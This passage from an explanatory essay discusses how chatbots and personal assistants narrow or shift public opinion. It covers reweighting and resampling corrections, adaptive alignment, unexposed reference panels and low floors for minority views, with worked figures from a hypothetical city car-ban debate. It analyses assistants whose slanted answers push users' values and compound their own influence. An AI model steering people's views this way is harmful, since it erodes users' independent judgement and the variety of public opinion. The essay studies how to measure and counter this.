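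The alternative is to leave people's exposure alone and correct for it afterwards. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested such a correction among people. Participants looked at 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. They earned money for correct answers and a bonus for every dot of one colour, which gave them a reason to see that colour as more common. They worked in waves of eight, and people in later waves saw how the previous wave had judged the same picture.

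The correction gives each judgement a weight:

weight = how likely the judgement is in the target population / how likely this person was to make it.

Suppose the target is the 60/40 split, and one resident favours restrictions nine times out of ten. Her vote for restrictions counts for 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and a vote for the ban counts for 0.4/0.1, or 4. The surprising judgement gets more weight because it gives others more information. Hardy and colleagues estimated each participant's bias from 16 judgements, then used weights calculated this way to resample the judgements shown to the next wave.

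| Experiment | Chose the bonus colour alone | In a network | In a network with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's judgements passed on | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| More biased people's judgements passed on more often | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Reweighting removed about four-fifths of the amplification in the first case and three-quarters in the second. It didn't significantly reduce accuracy, so people kept the benefit of learning from one another. Because the method needs a target distribution but no correct answer, it could in principle be used for opinions. Hardy and colleagues caution that it may work less well on complex topics tied to people's identities, which are very different from judging dots.

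The researchers weighted judgements by each person's bias, and nobody in their experiment used an AI. A chatbot developer could adapt the formula to weight ratings by the model's influence. If 60% of residents would choose restrictions over the ban without the chatbot, and 70% do after reading its answers, weighting ratings for restrictions by 0.86 and ratings for the ban by 1.33 restores the 60/40 split. This loses little information, since a thousand weighted ratings carry about as much as 955 unweighted ones.

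Weighting works less well when the chatbot's influence is strong. If 99% of people pick restrictions after using the chatbot, the ten in every thousand who still pick the ban get a weight of 40 each. Those ten people determine 40% of the result, and the thousand ratings provide only as much information as about 61 equally weighted ones. A few saboteurs among the ten could badly distort the result. If nobody picks the ban, there are no ratings for it to weight. The developer also has to know what people would have chosen without the chatbot, which again requires reference data.

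### Preserving variety without blocking change

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a remedy that ties a model to old data will also make it less responsive to those changes. Suppose 40% of residents favoured a full ban when the developer collected its reference letters. The city then tries a ban for a summer, shops' takings rise, and support climbs to 70%. The developer still takes half of each round's data from the old letters and the other half from new public text, in which the chatbot's view has a weight of b = 0.2.

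In the first city, where people keep their private views, the harm is small. The chatbot settles at 53% support for the ban, and residents' text at 67%. In the second city, where people adopt what they last expressed, support falls to 49% after ten rounds and eventually returns to 40%. The old letters undo the whole change of opinion unless people keep seeing what changed their minds, such as the shops' takings.

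Tomašev and colleagues make a general argument against fixed anchors of this kind. They prove that the more strongly a personal assistant pulls its user towards her past values, the further she falls behind a steadily changing world, so a fixed pull of any strength adds to her lag. Their remedy, adaptive alignment, weakens the pull when a user's values are far from what current conditions call for, then lets it recover. In a simulation of a sudden change, this let the user move away from her old values. But the assistant's picture of her was out of date, so it pulled her back once its influence recovered. Making the assistant learn faster at the same time prevented this.

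This works if the assistant only slows its user down. But suppose its answers are also slanted, always one unit to the same side of its picture of her values. The table uses the model's default strengths (b = 0.1, and 0.05 for the pull of the world). Its last two columns assume the world stays still, so any change in her values comes from the assistant.

| How quickly the assistant learns | Her lag behind a steadily changing world | Her shift after 20 steps, in units of slant | Her eventual shift |
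|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Grows without limit | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| A tenth of the way per step | 40 steps | 0.89 | 2 |
| Half of the way per step | 24 steps | 1.15 | 2 |

An assistant that learns quickly reduces the lag but also speeds up its influence on the user. It records the shift it caused as part of the user's values, then adds its slant again. An assistant that never learns can't do this, so its eventual effect is a third as large.

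A slant shared by everyone shifts the average without changing the spread. But if each assistant answers halfway between its user's values and a neutral position, the variance between two opposed groups falls to 25% of its original level when the assistants learn, at any speed, and to 44% when they never learn. Adaptive alignment therefore works well against outdated values, but it works poorly against a model's own influence and may make that influence worse.

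An assistant would have to distinguish changes in users' values caused by the world from changes it caused itself. The proposed rule assumes that the assistant can measure how far a user's values are from the ones conditions call for. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that rapid adjustment might cause oscillations, and that a real system would need a substitute for that measurement. If the substitute is what users currently say, it will include the assistant's influence.

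People outside the loop would be a better source of reference data. If the developer in the car-ban example replaced its old letters each round with new ones from residents who hadn't discussed the ban with a chatbot, the reference data would also show 70% support. Even in the second city, support would dip briefly and then return to 70%. A regularly renewed panel preserves variety and allows change, as long as its members are unexposed. The main obstacle is the cost of finding such people.

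### Who decides which views to protect?

Someone has to set the target for every remedy that uses one. By default this will be the developer, who could use the same tools to remove views as easily as to protect them. The researchers who designed the algorithm for buying reference data acknowledge that it could filter out specific content and call for transparency about which attributes it preserves.

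A representative survey would take some of that power away from the developer, but someone still has to choose the population. If a full ban has 20% support in the city centre and 5% in the surrounding region, a chatbot that serves both could reasonably use either figure. Another option is public deliberation. Tomašev and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, a project that took a model's guiding principles from a public process. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. The public could use a similar process to decide which positions a chatbot should keep representing.

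One serious objection is that preserving a particular spread of views is a value judgement. There is no reason to treat the range of opinion in 2020, or in any other year, as the right one. Some views deserve to lose support. A rule requiring 8% of letters to claim that the car ban had ruined the shops would spread an error, because the shops' takings had gone up. Developers also have good reason not to serve some preferences. Zhang and colleagues say they don't advocate deploying models optimised solely for any one of the values they studied.

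The objection is strongest against targets that fix every view's share and weaker against a low floor, which only keeps a view available. Suppose support for the ban has fallen to 1% of the chatbot's drafts, but residents who see such a draft prefer it by 60 to 40. With two drafts per choice, the ban's share grows to 6% after ten rounds and passes 50% after 25, but it could never recover from zero.

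A low floor also requires less protected material. In the image experiment, a floor of 1% would have required 5,500 units' worth of protected pictures per round, compared with 44,000 for 8%. A low floor lets readers' choices determine how popular each view is, although somebody still has to draw up the list of views. The developer could leave factual claims that evidence has refuted off the list and keep the floor for disagreements about what the city should do.
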